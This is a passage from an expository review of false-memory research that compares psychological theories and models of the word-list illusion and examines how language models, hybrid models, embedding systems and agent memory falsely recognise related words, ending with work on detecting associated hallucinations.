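Verbatim traces become inaccessible sooner than gist traces. The theory therefore predicts that people gradually lose the evidence that would let them reject "sleep" but keep much of the evidence that makes it seem right.

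### Measuring the two traces

People could say "yes" to "sleep" because of phantom recollection, familiarity or a guess. Remember/know judgments separate these causes only as well as people can describe their own experience. *Conjoint recognition and phantom recollection* (Brainerd and colleagues, 2001) instead estimates phantom recollection from the pattern of recognition responses.

In the original procedure, three groups study the same list and take the same test. One group is told to accept only studied words, another only unstudied words related to the list, and the third both. The model assigns a probability to each process that might occur when a word appears on the test. Within each type of word, a process can occur only if those listed above it have failed.

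| Parameter | Test word | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| I | Studied | The word brings back the verbatim trace of its own presentation |
| E | Studied | It brings back a different studied word, so the person wrongly concludes that this one is new |
| Sₜ | Studied | It only seems familiar in meaning |
| R | Lure | It brings back a studied word, so the person can tell that the lure is new (recollection rejection) |
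| P | Lure | It produces phantom recollection |
| Sᵣ | Lure | It only seems familiar in meaning |
| b₁, b₂, b₃ | Any | The person accepts the word by guessing, under each of the three instructions |

The last two possibilities for each type of word, familiarity and guessing, lead to acceptance under every instruction. Their combined contribution is:

Fₜ(b) = (1 − I)(1 − E)[Sₜ + (1 − Sₜ)b]

Fᵣ(b) = (1 − R)(1 − P)[Sᵣ + (1 − Sᵣ)b]

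The model's nine equations give the chance of accepting each type of word under each instruction:

| Test word | Accept studied only | Accept related only | Accept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied | I + Fₜ(b₁) | (1 − I)E + Fₜ(b₂) | I + (1 − I)E + Fₜ(b₃) |
| Lure | (1 − R)P + Fᵣ(b₁) | R + Fᵣ(b₂) | R + (1 − R)P + Fᵣ(b₃) |
| Unrelated | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |

A hypothetical case shows how the instructions separate the processes. Suppose people accept 10% of unrelated words under every instruction, and accept lures 62%, 42% and 82% of the time under the three instructions. Then Fᵣ is 0.62 + 0.42 − 0.82 = 0.22, and R is 0.42 − 0.22 = 0.20. (1 − R)P is 0.62 − 0.22 = 0.40, so P is 0.50. The equation for Fᵣ then gives an Sᵣ of 0.50. People wrongly call 62% of lures studied, and phantom recollection accounts for 40 of those 62 percentage points, or about 65% of the errors. Estimates from real DRM lists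 are similar, at 60% to 70%.

The full model has nine parameters and nine observed rates to fit, so it would fit any data. Researchers usually assume that two of the guessing rates are equal, which leaves one degree of freedom for testing the model.

The estimates also depend on the debatable assumption that a person who only finds "sleep" familiar will accept it as studied when asked for studied words, and as related when asked for related ones. Stahl and Klauer (2008), in *A Simplified Conjoint Recognition Paradigm for the Measurement of Gist and Verbatim*, note that the evidence for this assumption was indirect, and that a few of their own students had trouble with the instruction to accept only related words. In their simpler version, a single group labels each word as studied, related or new, and an extra parameter measures how people choose between the first two labels when they remember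 only the gist.

Stahl and Klauer regard such models as measuring tools, not as complete theories of recognition, so a good fit is weak evidence that two traces exist. Stronger evidence is that different manipulations affect different parameters. In their experiments, repeating words on the list raised a verbatim parameter but neither gist parameter, while including more members of each category raised both gist parameters. Liu and Brainerd reviewed 26 articles that used the simpler method, covering 176 experimental conditions, and concluded that it separates verbatim from gist memory. They also found that the method's test format makes recollection rejection harder.

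### Same associations, different meanings

Critics of fuzzy-trace theory have persistently objected that nobody had said how to measure the gist of a list in advance. Inferring strong gist from high false recall would be circular, and using backward associative strength as the measure would make the theory hard to distinguish from its rival. Coane and colleagues describe a study that addresses this objection, in which Brainerd and colleagues obtained a separate measure of gist strength for 120 four-word lists. Gist strength predicted false recognition at every level of associative strength, but associative strength predicted it only when gist was weak.

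Coane and colleagues also built pairs of lists with equal associative strength. For the lure "dog", one list contained words such as "bone" and "bark", while the other contained words such as "cat" and "wolf", which share features with dogs. The second kind of list produced more false recall and false recognition. Activation-monitoring theory doesn't predict this difference, since about the same activation should reach "dog" in both cases. The theory's defenders can reply that activation also spreads along separate links based on meaning, and that word-association norms don't capture all of this activation.

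Fuzzy-trace theory explains the difference more easily, because cats and wolves give the list a more coherent meaning. Two details fit the theory less well. People had more trouble guessing the missing word from the lists that shared features, although a stronger gist should make that word easier to identify. The difference also appeared when people took the test immediately after studying only six words, even though their verbatim memory should still have been good.

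Results from other lists support the activation account. The lure "fall" is related to "stumble" and "trip" in one sense and to "autumn" and "leaves" in another. Lists that mixed the two meanings produced as many false memories as lists with a single meaning and the same associative strength. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts fewer, because a mixed list should leave two weak gist traces. A later experiment gives the theory some support, since people falsely recalled more lures when the list presented one meaning at a time, but only on a delayed test.

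The clearest evidence for activation comes from lists with no obvious theme. In the norms, "faucet", "yacht" and "pool" have no direct association with "river", but they are linked to "water", "boat" and "swim", which are directly associated with it. People who studied such lists rarely recalled "river", and few could guess it when asked for the missing word. They still falsely recognized it more often than chance errors would explain. They also responded to it faster in other tasks. This effect weakened as more test words came between the list and "river", as expected if activation fades.

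Warning people about the missing word, or asking them to guess it, reduced false recognition for ordinary lists but increased it for these lists. Coane and colleagues suggest that searching for the missing word activates it further, and that people who fail to identify it can't use the warning to rule it out. Fuzzy-trace theory does not readily explain the errors, because it is hard to see what gist people could extract from faucets, yachts and pools.

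### Words that only sound alike

People also falsely remember a lure such as "sleep" after studying words that sound and look like it, such as "sleet", "keep" and "steep". Activation-monitoring theory can account for this by including links between similar-sounding words, as many theories of word recognition do. Fuzzy-trace theory has more difficulty because gist is supposed to be about meaning. Its traditional account is that similar surface features make verbatim traces harder to use for rejecting lures. This explains why people fail to reject the lure, but not why it seemed right to them.

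In *Representation of shared surface information and false memory for abstract versus concrete*, Nieznański, Ford and Obidziński (2023) propose that gist can include shared visual or sound patterns as well as shared meaning. They tested this with abstract shapes chosen not to resemble objects or animals. The parameter for gist retrieval still contributed to false recognition of shapes people had not studied.

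This change solves one problem but raises another. In tests given seconds after the list, lists of similar-sounding words produce more false recognition than lists of words related in meaning, but after longer delays the order reverses. If similar sounds leave a gist trace, that trace seems to fade quickly, yet the theory explains why false memories last by saying that gist is durable. Its defenders would need to propose two kinds of gist that people forget at different rates.

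Neither theory easily explains false memories for made-up words that share sounds, because such words have no place in a person's existing network and no meaning from which to form a gist.

### Repeated study, delay and divided attention

Studying a list repeatedly, or for longer, usually improves memory for its words and often reduces false recall. In fuzzy-trace theory, better verbatim traces make recollection rejection easier. In activation-monitoring theory, more detailed memories of the list make monitoring easier, but each repetition should also activate the lure again, so false recall could rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

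Unlike repeated study, repeated testing gives people no new chance to learn the words. Coburn and colleagues review an experiment in which people took three recall tests in one session. Recall of lures increased across the tests, but recall of studied words did not. The experimenters suggested that each attempt gave people practice in using the gist. When people also studied the lists three times, they recalled studied words more often than lures.

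Fuzzy-trace theory makes the bolder prediction about delays, that memories of lures will outlast memories of studied words. The evidence supports this better for recall than for recognition. Coburn and colleagues think activation can also explain long-lasting lures, because a lure like "sleep" gets activation from many words and may end up with a stronger representation than any one of them. They think activation more easily explains false memories that occur after three or four seconds, because verbatim memory should still be good then.

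Mak and colleagues had trouble deriving a clear prediction from fuzzy-trace theory for their experiment on sleep, because the theory did not specify whether sleep would strengthen verbatim traces, gist traces or both. Activation-monitoring theory more clearly predicted an increase in false recall, assuming that activation spreads better during sleep, but it did not predict what would happen to recall of the studied words. The researchers found that both false recall and recall of the studied words increased, which either theory can explain after the fact.

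Activation-monitoring theory and fuzzy-trace theory can both explain why people who do a second task while studying a list still produce false memories. Activation-monitoring theory predicts this because spreading activation is supposed to be automatic, while monitoring takes effort. In fuzzy-trace theory, a distracted person should form poorer verbatim traces and so be less able to use recollection rejection. The result can't count against fuzzy-trace theory unless the theory specifies how much attention people need to extract the gist.

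### Models that add up similarities

Computational models have to specify what people store and how they use it. In global-similarity models, a word seems familiar if it resembles the contents of memory as a whole. The best known, MINERVA 2, stores each studied word as a vector of features. When a test word appears, the model computes its similarity S to every stored vector. A value of 1 means that two vectors are identical, and 0 that they have nothing in common. It then cubes the similarities and adds them up:

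familiarity = S₁³ + S₂³ + … + Sₙ³

Cubing gives close matches much more weight than distant ones, but many moderate matches can still add up to a high total. Suppose a list has 15 words, each with a similarity of 0.3 to the others, and the lure has a similarity of 0.45 to all of them. A studied word matches itself perfectly and the other 14 slightly, for a total of 1 + 14 × 0.027 = 1.38. The lure has no perfect match, but its total is 15 × 0.091 = 1.37. An unrelated word with a similarity of 0.1 to each would get only 0.015. In the model, the lure would therefore be about as familiar as a word from the list, even if it was not activated during study and no separate gist was stored.

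The model's features can represent sounds or shapes as well as meanings, so it readily explains false memories for made-up words. It can also explain the extra errors for lists with shared features and for lists with two meanings. It less easily explains the results for the "river" lists, where warnings increased errors instead of reducing them. To explain why sound-based and meaning-based errors change differently with delay, the model would have to give the features different weights over time.

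A modeler who can choose the features freely can fit almost any result. One way to avoid this is to use word vectors learned from text, where words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The similarities are then fixed before anyone studies a list, and the model makes a definite prediction for each lure. *From vector spaces to DRM lists* (Petilli, Marelli and colleagues, 2024) presents software that uses the same similarities to build new lists automatically.

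How well such a model predicts differences between lists depends on what its vectors capture. Coane and colleagues matched their two kinds of "dog" list on associative strength and on distance in latent semantic analysis, an early method for learning word vectors from text. A similarity model using those vectors should predict roughly equal false recognition for both, but people made more errors on the lists with shared features. The vectors evidently miss some of the similarity that people respond to.

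### A model that reconstructs the list

The familiarity score in MINERVA 2 explains why people recognize a lure, but not how they come up with it in a recall test. Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, treat recall as reconstruction. One network in their model represents the hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming new memories, and stores an event after a single exposure. A second network represents areas of the cortex and learns the usual structure of events by training on replayed memories. This second network compresses each event into a small set of numbers, called latent variables, and reconstructs the event from them. Predictable parts of an event need little separate storage because the second network can fill them in.

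*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* applies a similar idea to whole stories. Its model stores 500 short stories in compressed form, and a language model rebuilds each one from its compressed form. As the language model trains further on the rebuilt stories, its versions get closer to the stored ones, but some distortions remain.

To simulate false recall, Spens and Burgess trained the second network on word counts from simple stories, so that it learned which words tend to occur together. They then stored each DRM list as a label marking the occasion, together with the latent variables for its words. Given only the label, the model retrieved the latent variables and used them to compute a score for every word in its vocabulary. Words that scored above 0.5 counted as recalled. The lure often passed this threshold, because latent variables that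 produce "bed" and "tired" tend to produce "sleep" too. Like people, the model also omitted some studied words and recalled a few other related words that were not on the list.

The latent variables work much like a gist trace, and their contents come from learned associations, so the model combines elements of both theories. The simulation has no monitoring or recollection rejection, which suggests that a system can produce the basic error without either safeguard. This doesn't show that people lack these safeguards, and the current model can't explain why a warning reduces people's errors.

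Spens and Burgess tested the model on parts of 20 DRM lists and found that it recalled more lures from longer lists, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between list length and false recall. People show a similar trend, but this correlation describes only the model's behavior. It doesn't measure how closely the model matches people or how well it predicts which lists of the same length will produce the most errors. A harder test would be whether the model recalls "window" much more often than "king".

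## Do language models falsely recognize words related to a list?

In most direct tests, language models with the list in their prompt reject nearly all critical lures, such as "sleep" for a list containing "bed", "rest" and "tired". Models have learned strong associations between these words and "sleep" that might lead them to make the same mistake as people, but unlike a person in a memory experiment, they can still read the list while they answer. They accept far more lures when experimenters take away their access to the exact words.

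### Tests with the list in the prompt

In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), six open models received 12 word lists in the first message of a conversation. Each of the next 168 messages asked whether a particular word had been on any list. The researchers used 30 variants of the instructions and layout, so that the results would not depend on one phrasing. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. They accepted the following shares of each kind of word:

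| Model | Critical lures | Other unstudied words | Studied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 20.2% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.1% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.7% | 32.8% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

People who studied these lists in an earlier experiment accepted about 70% of the lures. Gemma-2-9B was the only model to show a sizable humanlike effect. It accepted 20% of the lures, which is only two or three words because each list had one lure. Qwen2-7B made more errors, but it accepted unrelated words just as often as lures, so its errors came from a general bias toward accepting words.

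Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 eight of the classic lists, 120 words in total. The model recognized every studied word, whether the test came immediately or after math problems. It also accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of other unstudied words. Two smaller open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, accepted no lures.

Cao and colleagues count the GPT-4.1 result as a similarity between models and people, which seems generous. With eight lists, 11.4% is less than one lure per test, and the gap between lures and other words is six percentage points, compared with more than 50 in the 1995 experiments.

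### When both halves of a fact are familiar

GPT-4.1 made many more errors in another of their experiments, which tested memory for pairs. Suppose someone learns that the doctor is in the bank and that the doctor is in the park. Psychologists say that "doctor" has a fan of 2, because two studied facts mention it. In what is called the fan effect, people usually take longer to recognize a fact as the fan of its parts increases, and they often make more errors. The unstudied test items are recombined pairs, such as a doctor and a church that both appeared in the list but never together.

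With 32 facts about people and places, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 99.1% at a fan of 1 to 91.5% at a fan of 2. Cao and colleagues then raised the fan as high as 20, using invented names for objects and locations that could not have appeared in the model's training data. Each of the five runs had 980 studied pairs and 980 recombined ones.

They also measured how strongly the model leaned toward each answer, using the probabilities it gave to "old" and "new":

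a = log [P(old) / P(new)]

This log-odds score is 0 when the model gives both answers the same probability, positive when "old" is more probable, and negative when "new" is more probable. With natural logarithms, a score of −4.7 means a probability of about 1% for "old", and 6.6 means about 99.9%.

| | Fan of 1 | Fan of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| Recombined pairs accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% |
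| Average score, studied pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Average score, recombined pairs | −4.7 | about 0 |

The model kept track of the studied pairs, but the recombined pairs came to look more and more like them. The figures for a fan of 20 need some caution, because 20 objects and 20 locations allow only 400 pairs and the model studied 400 pairs at that level. If those were all different, the experimenters must have built the unstudied pairs by some method other than recombining items within the level. However, false alarms had already started to rise at a fan of 3, where this problem does not occur.

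False alarms also rose as the test went on, from 12.7% in the first block of questions to 64.9% in the last, while hits stayed above 95%. Every question stayed in the context, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer context from that of a later position in the test. The earlier questions also repeated the same objects and locations, which may have made them even more familiar. De Langis and colleagues found no such decline in accuracy over their 168 questions about single words.

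Cao and colleagues compare two explanations from human memory research. In ACT-R, a computational theory of cognition, a cue divides its activation among all the facts linked to it. A higher fan, meaning more linked facts, should therefore weaken the evidence for studied pairs, but GPT-4.1's evidence for them got slightly stronger. Global-similarity models such as MINERVA 2 fit the results better, because each half of a recombined pair resembles many stored facts and the resemblances add up. Some human data look similar. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, false alarms rose from 9% to 22% as the fan went from 1 to 4, and hits did not consistently fall.

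The difference between the two kinds of test is probably due to what the model can find in the text. "Sleep" appears nowhere in its list, so a search for the word finds nothing. But both halves of a recombined pair appear, perhaps 20 times each, so the model has to work out that they never appeared together.

### Taking away the exact words

If models avoid lures because they can access the text, removing that access should bring the errors back. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test this with models that store their context in two forms.

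Most language models rely on attention. The model stores vectors for each token in a cache, which grows with the text, and it can draw on the vectors of any earlier token when it processes a new one. A recurrent layer instead keeps a state of fixed size, which it updates after every token, so it has to compress a long text into the same space as a short one. Hybrid models have both attention and recurrent layers.

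The experimenters ran a hybrid model over a list of 8 to 10 associated words and saved the cache and the recurrent state. They then restored both, only the cache, or only the state, and asked, "Was the exact word 'sleep' in the list?" Each test also had a control question about a word unrelated to the list and another about a word on the list. They used 100 lists of each kind for each model.

With both stores intact, all six models rejected every lure. The table gives the share of "yes" answers with only one store:

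| Model | State only: lures | State only: unrelated words | State only: words on the list | Cache only: lures | Cache only: unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 93% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 48% | 29% | 20% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 72% | 5% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 99% | 60% | 56% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 100% | 32% | 11% |

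Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, the two main models in the study, show the expected pattern of false recognition, and Qwen3.5-9B shows it most clearly. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-9B almost never accepted unrelated words, but it accepted lures, which are related words that weren't on the list, nearly as often as listed words. Its d′ was about 3.8 for distinguishing listed words from unrelated ones, but only 0.25 for distinguishing them from lures. This result is the closest match to human false recognition in any of these tests. The students in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment had values of about 3.1 and 0.1.

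The other three models fit the pattern less well. Falcon-H1-7B answered "yes" to more than half of the unrelated words when it had only the cache, so its errors in that condition have little to do with association. Qwen3.5-27B accepted lures equally often with either store. The experimenters ran the test only once on the two largest models and three times on the others.

Further tests suggest that the cache supplies specific words, while the recurrent state preserves the general manner of responding. When the smaller models were asked for an entry in a small dictionary or for the word at a given position in a list, they always failed with the state alone but were right 64% to 99% of the time with the cache alone. After the instruction "Answer only in French", Qwen3.5-4B usually replied in French with the state alone, but almost never with the cache alone.

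The attention cache seems to function here like a verbatim trace in fuzzy-trace theory, and the recurrent state like a gist trace. The analogy is limited to function, because verbatim traces fade, whereas the cache stays intact as long as the text remains in the context.

Erasing one store puts a model in a state it never encountered in training, since the two normally develop together, and this mismatch could cause some of its errors. The model's rejection of unrelated words partly addresses this concern, because general disruption would not explain why it accepted "sleep" but rejected them. Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another, so that neither store was empty. The models usually answered with facts from the first text in the language of the second. This supports the idea that the stores have different roles, but the researchers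 did not repeat the lure test under these more natural conditions.

They also tested whether the recurrent state would lead models to combine parts of different words, a mistake that people make too. For example, a list might include "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the model would be asked about "sunlight". With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of these combinations, compared with 18% of words when only the first part had been on the list and 5% when only the second had. The effect was smaller in Qwen3.5-9B and Falcon-H1-3B, which accepted 17% and 15% of the combinations. It was absent in Qwen3.5-27B, which said "yes" about half the time even if only one part had appeared. With only the state, the three smaller models also recognized just 27% to 53% of the compounds that were on the list. The evidence for this kind of error is much weaker than the evidence for false recognition of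 lures.

### Does the geometry of meaning produce false memories?

Many search systems, including those that look up documents for language models, use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

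In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) tested a system on the 24 lists from Roediger and McDermott's second experiment. The system accepted test words that were similar enough to what it had stored. They tried similarity thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and chose 0.82, where the system accepted 14 of the 24 critical lures (58.3%) and no unrelated words. They compare this with a human rate of about 55% and argue that false memories follow from organizing information by meaning.

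The system's result does not match people's on the same kind of test. The system performs a recognition test, but the 55% is how often Roediger and McDermott's students falsely recalled the lure. On recognition tests in the same two experiments, students accepted 72% to 84% of lures.

The result also depends heavily on the threshold. Barman and colleagues chose the threshold without reference to the human figure, but the lures' scores happen to fall very close to it. In the four lists whose similarities they print, the lures score 0.819, 0.821, 0.830 and 0.835. A threshold of 0.81 would accept all four, and a threshold of 0.84 would accept none. Each studied word scores 1.000 because it matches itself exactly, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept every studied word on these lists and reject every lure. People can't separate them this way, because a lure can seem as familiar to them as a studied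 word.

The same group's follow-up, *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), compares several kinds of memory on the same lists. This time the system compared each test word with the average of the list's vectors. The embedding model from the first paper again accepted 58.3% of lures, now at a threshold of 0.864. Another embedding model accepted 20.8%. Keyword search and Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with the list in its prompt, accepted none. The group attributes the language model's result to its ability to check the literal sequence of tokens, an external record that human memory lacks.

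They also prove that under some conditions no threshold can help. Suppose a system scores each word with a single weighted sum of the numbers in its vector, and the lure's vector is a weighted average of the studied words' vectors. The lure's score is then the same weighted average of the studied words' scores. An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, so any threshold that accepts all the studied words also accepts the lure. The result still holds if the lure's vector is only close to such an average, as long as the studied words clear the threshold by a large enough margin.

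The proof does not cover a system that compares a test word with each stored vector in turn, because a studied word then has a perfect match and the lure does not. The outcome depends on whether the system keeps the individual items or only a blend of them. This agrees with the results for hybrid models, whose recurrent state is a kind of blend.

A model's weights don't hold a separate record of each fact either. When the group asked Qwen2.5-7B factual questions with no supporting text, it answered every question correctly when the fact had fewer than 50 close neighbors in a sample of Wikipedia, but only 11% when the fact had more than 1,000. Interference between similar facts could explain this, although the questions may also have differed in difficulty for other reasons.

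### Have the models seen these lists before?

The classic word lists appear in many papers and textbooks, usually with a statement that "sleep" was the missing word. A model might reject "sleep" because it was trained on descriptions of the experiment, which is a serious objection to the tests that used published lists. Such training could also make a model more likely to falsely recognize "sleep", since text that discusses the word alongside its list would strengthen the association between them.

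In pilot runs for *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 named the missing words of the classic lists, which is direct evidence that it knew those lists. Zou therefore tested it on new lists built from word-association norms. The model accepted no lures in any of 30 runs, so at least a recent and capable model can reject lures without relying on knowledge of the published lists.

Familiarity with the lists also can't explain the results for hybrid models. Any knowledge of the experiment is in a model's weights, which are the same whether it keeps its cache or its recurrent state. But Qwen3.5-4B accepted 87% of lures in one case and none in the other.

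### Long contexts, summaries and agent memory

Models increasingly work as agents over days or weeks, and much of what they have read no longer fits in their context, so they depend on notes, summaries or a search through stored text. Such an agent may be closer to a person who has to remember a list they can no longer see.

Zou ran an experiment of this kind. The agent went through ten simulated days of conversation, and each night it rewrote its memory, a set of text notes with a size limit. It saw the word lists on day 11. The agent rejected every lure both that evening, with the day's transcript available, and after the nightly rewrite, when it had only its notes. Zou points out that the agent cannot read back a word it never wrote down. The notes also seem to have kept lists nearly word for word, since the agent could still recall 93% to 100% of another list in order. This makes the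 test easy. A harder version would force the agent to reduce each list to a short description of its theme.

*eMEM* (2026), which describes a memory system for robots, adapts the test to household objects. A simulated robot tours a house, and the agent then answers questions about what was in a room. Some questions are about an object that would fit there but was absent, such as a microwave in a kitchen. The agent scored 86.7 out of 100 over 60 questions. That is only about 7 points more than it would have scored by always answering "yes", because the test included four real objects for each absent one.

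In a smaller comparison with 19 questions, the full system scored 84.2 and a version limited to similarity search and time filters scored 57.9. This gap is not clear evidence that similarity alone produces false memories, because the limited version gave eight wrong answers and only about four of the questions can have been about absent objects. It must also have missed several objects that were there. The full system scored 89.5 with keyword matching turned off, so exact word matching does not seem to be what protected it from lures, though a difference of one question in 19 is weak evidence.

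In *The Price of Meaning*, Qwen2.5-7B almost always found a given fact in its context among fewer than 100 similar ones, but almost never among 200 or more. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and current models can probably handle many more similar facts. Together with GPT-4.1's growing false alarms, the result suggests that having the exact text in a long context is not enough if the model can't pick out the right part.

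Agents can also introduce errors when they summarize past interactions. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined the memories that agents write when they do this. When the text a memory cited did not support it, a search of the wider history found support in nearly 60% of cases. But 17% to 21% of the memories remained unsupported. In some cases, the agent had combined true facts into a stronger claim that the history did not support. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents often benefit from records of individual episodes, but do not reliably turn them into lasting general lessons. It recommends keeping the original episodes separate from the summaries instead of repeatedly rewriting both together, which would let the agent check its summaries against the originals.

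## Can a model's confidence expose its associative errors?

Confidence usually doesn't expose a model's associative errors, at least when researchers measure it by token probability or by how often the model repeats an answer. A model that answers from its weights has no source text to check. If it has learned a strong link between the subject of a question and a wrong answer, it tends to give that answer about as confidently as it gives correct ones. The same measures are good at catching guesses about people the model has learned little about. Most errors in the main experiment were such guesses, so a detector could get a decent overall score while missing the associative errors.

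### How a model recalls a fact

Cheang and colleagues start from an account of correct recall that Geva and colleagues proposed in 2023. It has three steps. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model does roughly the following:

1. In the early layers, it enriches the hidden states for "Barack Obama" with attributes it has learned about him.
2. In the middle layers, attention moves this information to the last token, "of", where the model has to predict the next word.
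3. In the upper layers, it reads out the attribute that the sentence calls for and gives "Honolulu" a high probability.

A strong association between Obama and Chicago could lead a model to produce "Chicago" through the same process that produces a correct answer. The hidden states would then look much as they do for a correct answer, and a detector that reads them would have little evidence of the error.

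### Sorting errors by their dependence on the subject

To test this idea, Cheang and colleagues had two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. The set had no birthplaces, so the "Chicago" example was not a test item. For each wrong answer, they ran the model again while blocking attention from the subject's name, so that the model could no longer use the name to predict the next word.

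They measured how much the output probabilities changed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

P is the model's probabilities with access to the name, and Q is its probabilities without it. KL(P ‖ M) is the average of log(P/M), weighted by P. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they share no possible answers.

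An error counts as an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the average for correct answers. Otherwise it counts as unassociated. This gave the following totals:

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About one in six of LLaMA's errors was associated, as was about one in seven of Mistral's. These shares depend heavily on how well known the subjects are. Cheang and colleagues grouped the subjects by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. In the least-viewed group, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 34% and 14%, so about 29% of the errors were associated. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, they will see associated errors more often than they would expect from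 the totals.

### Wrong answers that take the usual route

Cheang and colleagues then interfered with each of the three steps separately, by corrupting the subject's hidden states, blocking attention from the subject over a few layers at a time, or corrupting the last token's hidden state. Each change affected associated errors about as much as it affected correct answers, and at about the same layers. Unassociated errors depended much less on the subject.

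Other measurements of LLaMA are consistent with this. The hidden-state vectors for the subject had nearly the same average length for associated errors as for correct answers, but were about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors. At layer 25, the last-token states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors. The states for unassociated errors are probably more alike because, when the model has little information about the person, the last-token state mostly reflects the wording of the sentence, which is the same for everyone.

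For correct answers and associated errors, the model also concentrated its output probability on a few possibilities, so the entropy was low. For unassociated errors, it spread the probability over many names or dates.

### What the detectors pick up

Cheang and colleagues tested several detectors on associated and unassociated errors separately. Most tests used 200 wrong answers and 200 correct ones, with results averaged over five random splits of the data. The consistency test, which compared five sampled answers to each question, was a smaller separate experiment. The table gives the AUROC, for which 0.5 is no better than guessing:

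| Signal | LLaMA: associated | LLaMA: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Consistency of five answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
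| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

Token probability did not help identify associated errors. Repeated answers and probes worked slightly better but were still unreliable. At a typical cut-off, the best LLaMA probe detected 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, it detected 87% and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers.

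In the table, popularity detected unassociated errors about as well as token probability did, even though a count of Wikipedia page views contains no information about the model's answer. Much of what looks like a model's awareness of its own mistakes could therefore reflect how obscure the subject is.

A single overall score would hide the failure on associated errors. The overall AUROC is an average weighted by the number of errors of each kind. For LLaMA's token probability:

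(1,406 × 0.49 + 7,381 × 0.86) / 8,787 = 0.80

A developer who saw only the overall score of 0.80 could not tell that the detector was useless for one error in six. If both AUROCs stayed the same for the most-viewed subjects, the overall score for those subjects would be 0.75, which still looks respectable.

Cheang and colleagues also tried refusal tuning, which trains a model to decline questions it would get wrong. They trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so the training did not teach it to tell associated errors from correct answers.

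Training the model directly on associated errors hardly helped. It then refused 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues think this is because associated errors share no pattern, since the model's hidden states for them mostly reflect the particular person in the question.

### Did the labels build in the result?

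The labels come from an attention experiment, so attention unsurprisingly matters more for associated errors than for unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that corrupting the hidden states of the subject or the last token also strongly affects both correct answers and associated errors, and that they did not use these interventions to assign the labels.

This reply is only partly convincing. By their own account, information about the subject reaches the last token mainly through attention, so an answer that depends on this connection will almost inevitably depend on the hidden states at either end of it. The findings about popularity are better independent evidence, because page views were not used in the labeling.

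A further problem with the token-probability result, which the reply doesn't address, is that confident answers tend to have a higher divergence. Suppose that without the name, a model gives each of ten cities a probability of 10%. If it gives Chicago 91% and each other city 1% once it can use the name, the divergence is 0.55. If it gives Chicago 28% and each other city 8%, the divergence is only 0.04. The procedure therefore tends to label confident errors as associated and less confident ones as unassociated before anyone compares their token probabilities.

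Cheang and colleagues also applied the cut-off only to the errors, so they compared associated errors with above-average divergence to all correct answers, including those with low divergence. Some of the gap between 0.49 and 0.86 probably comes from this selection. Token probability does fail to expose the 1,406 errors, but it is less certain that association makes them different.

### Measuring association from Wikipedia

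A better test would measure association without using the model's own probabilities. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, came close to this by counting Wikipedia articles. They put factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark to four models, including GPT-5, and took the most common of ten answers to each question. They measured the strength of the association between the question's subject and the answer by dividing the number of articles that mentioned both by the number that mentioned at least one.

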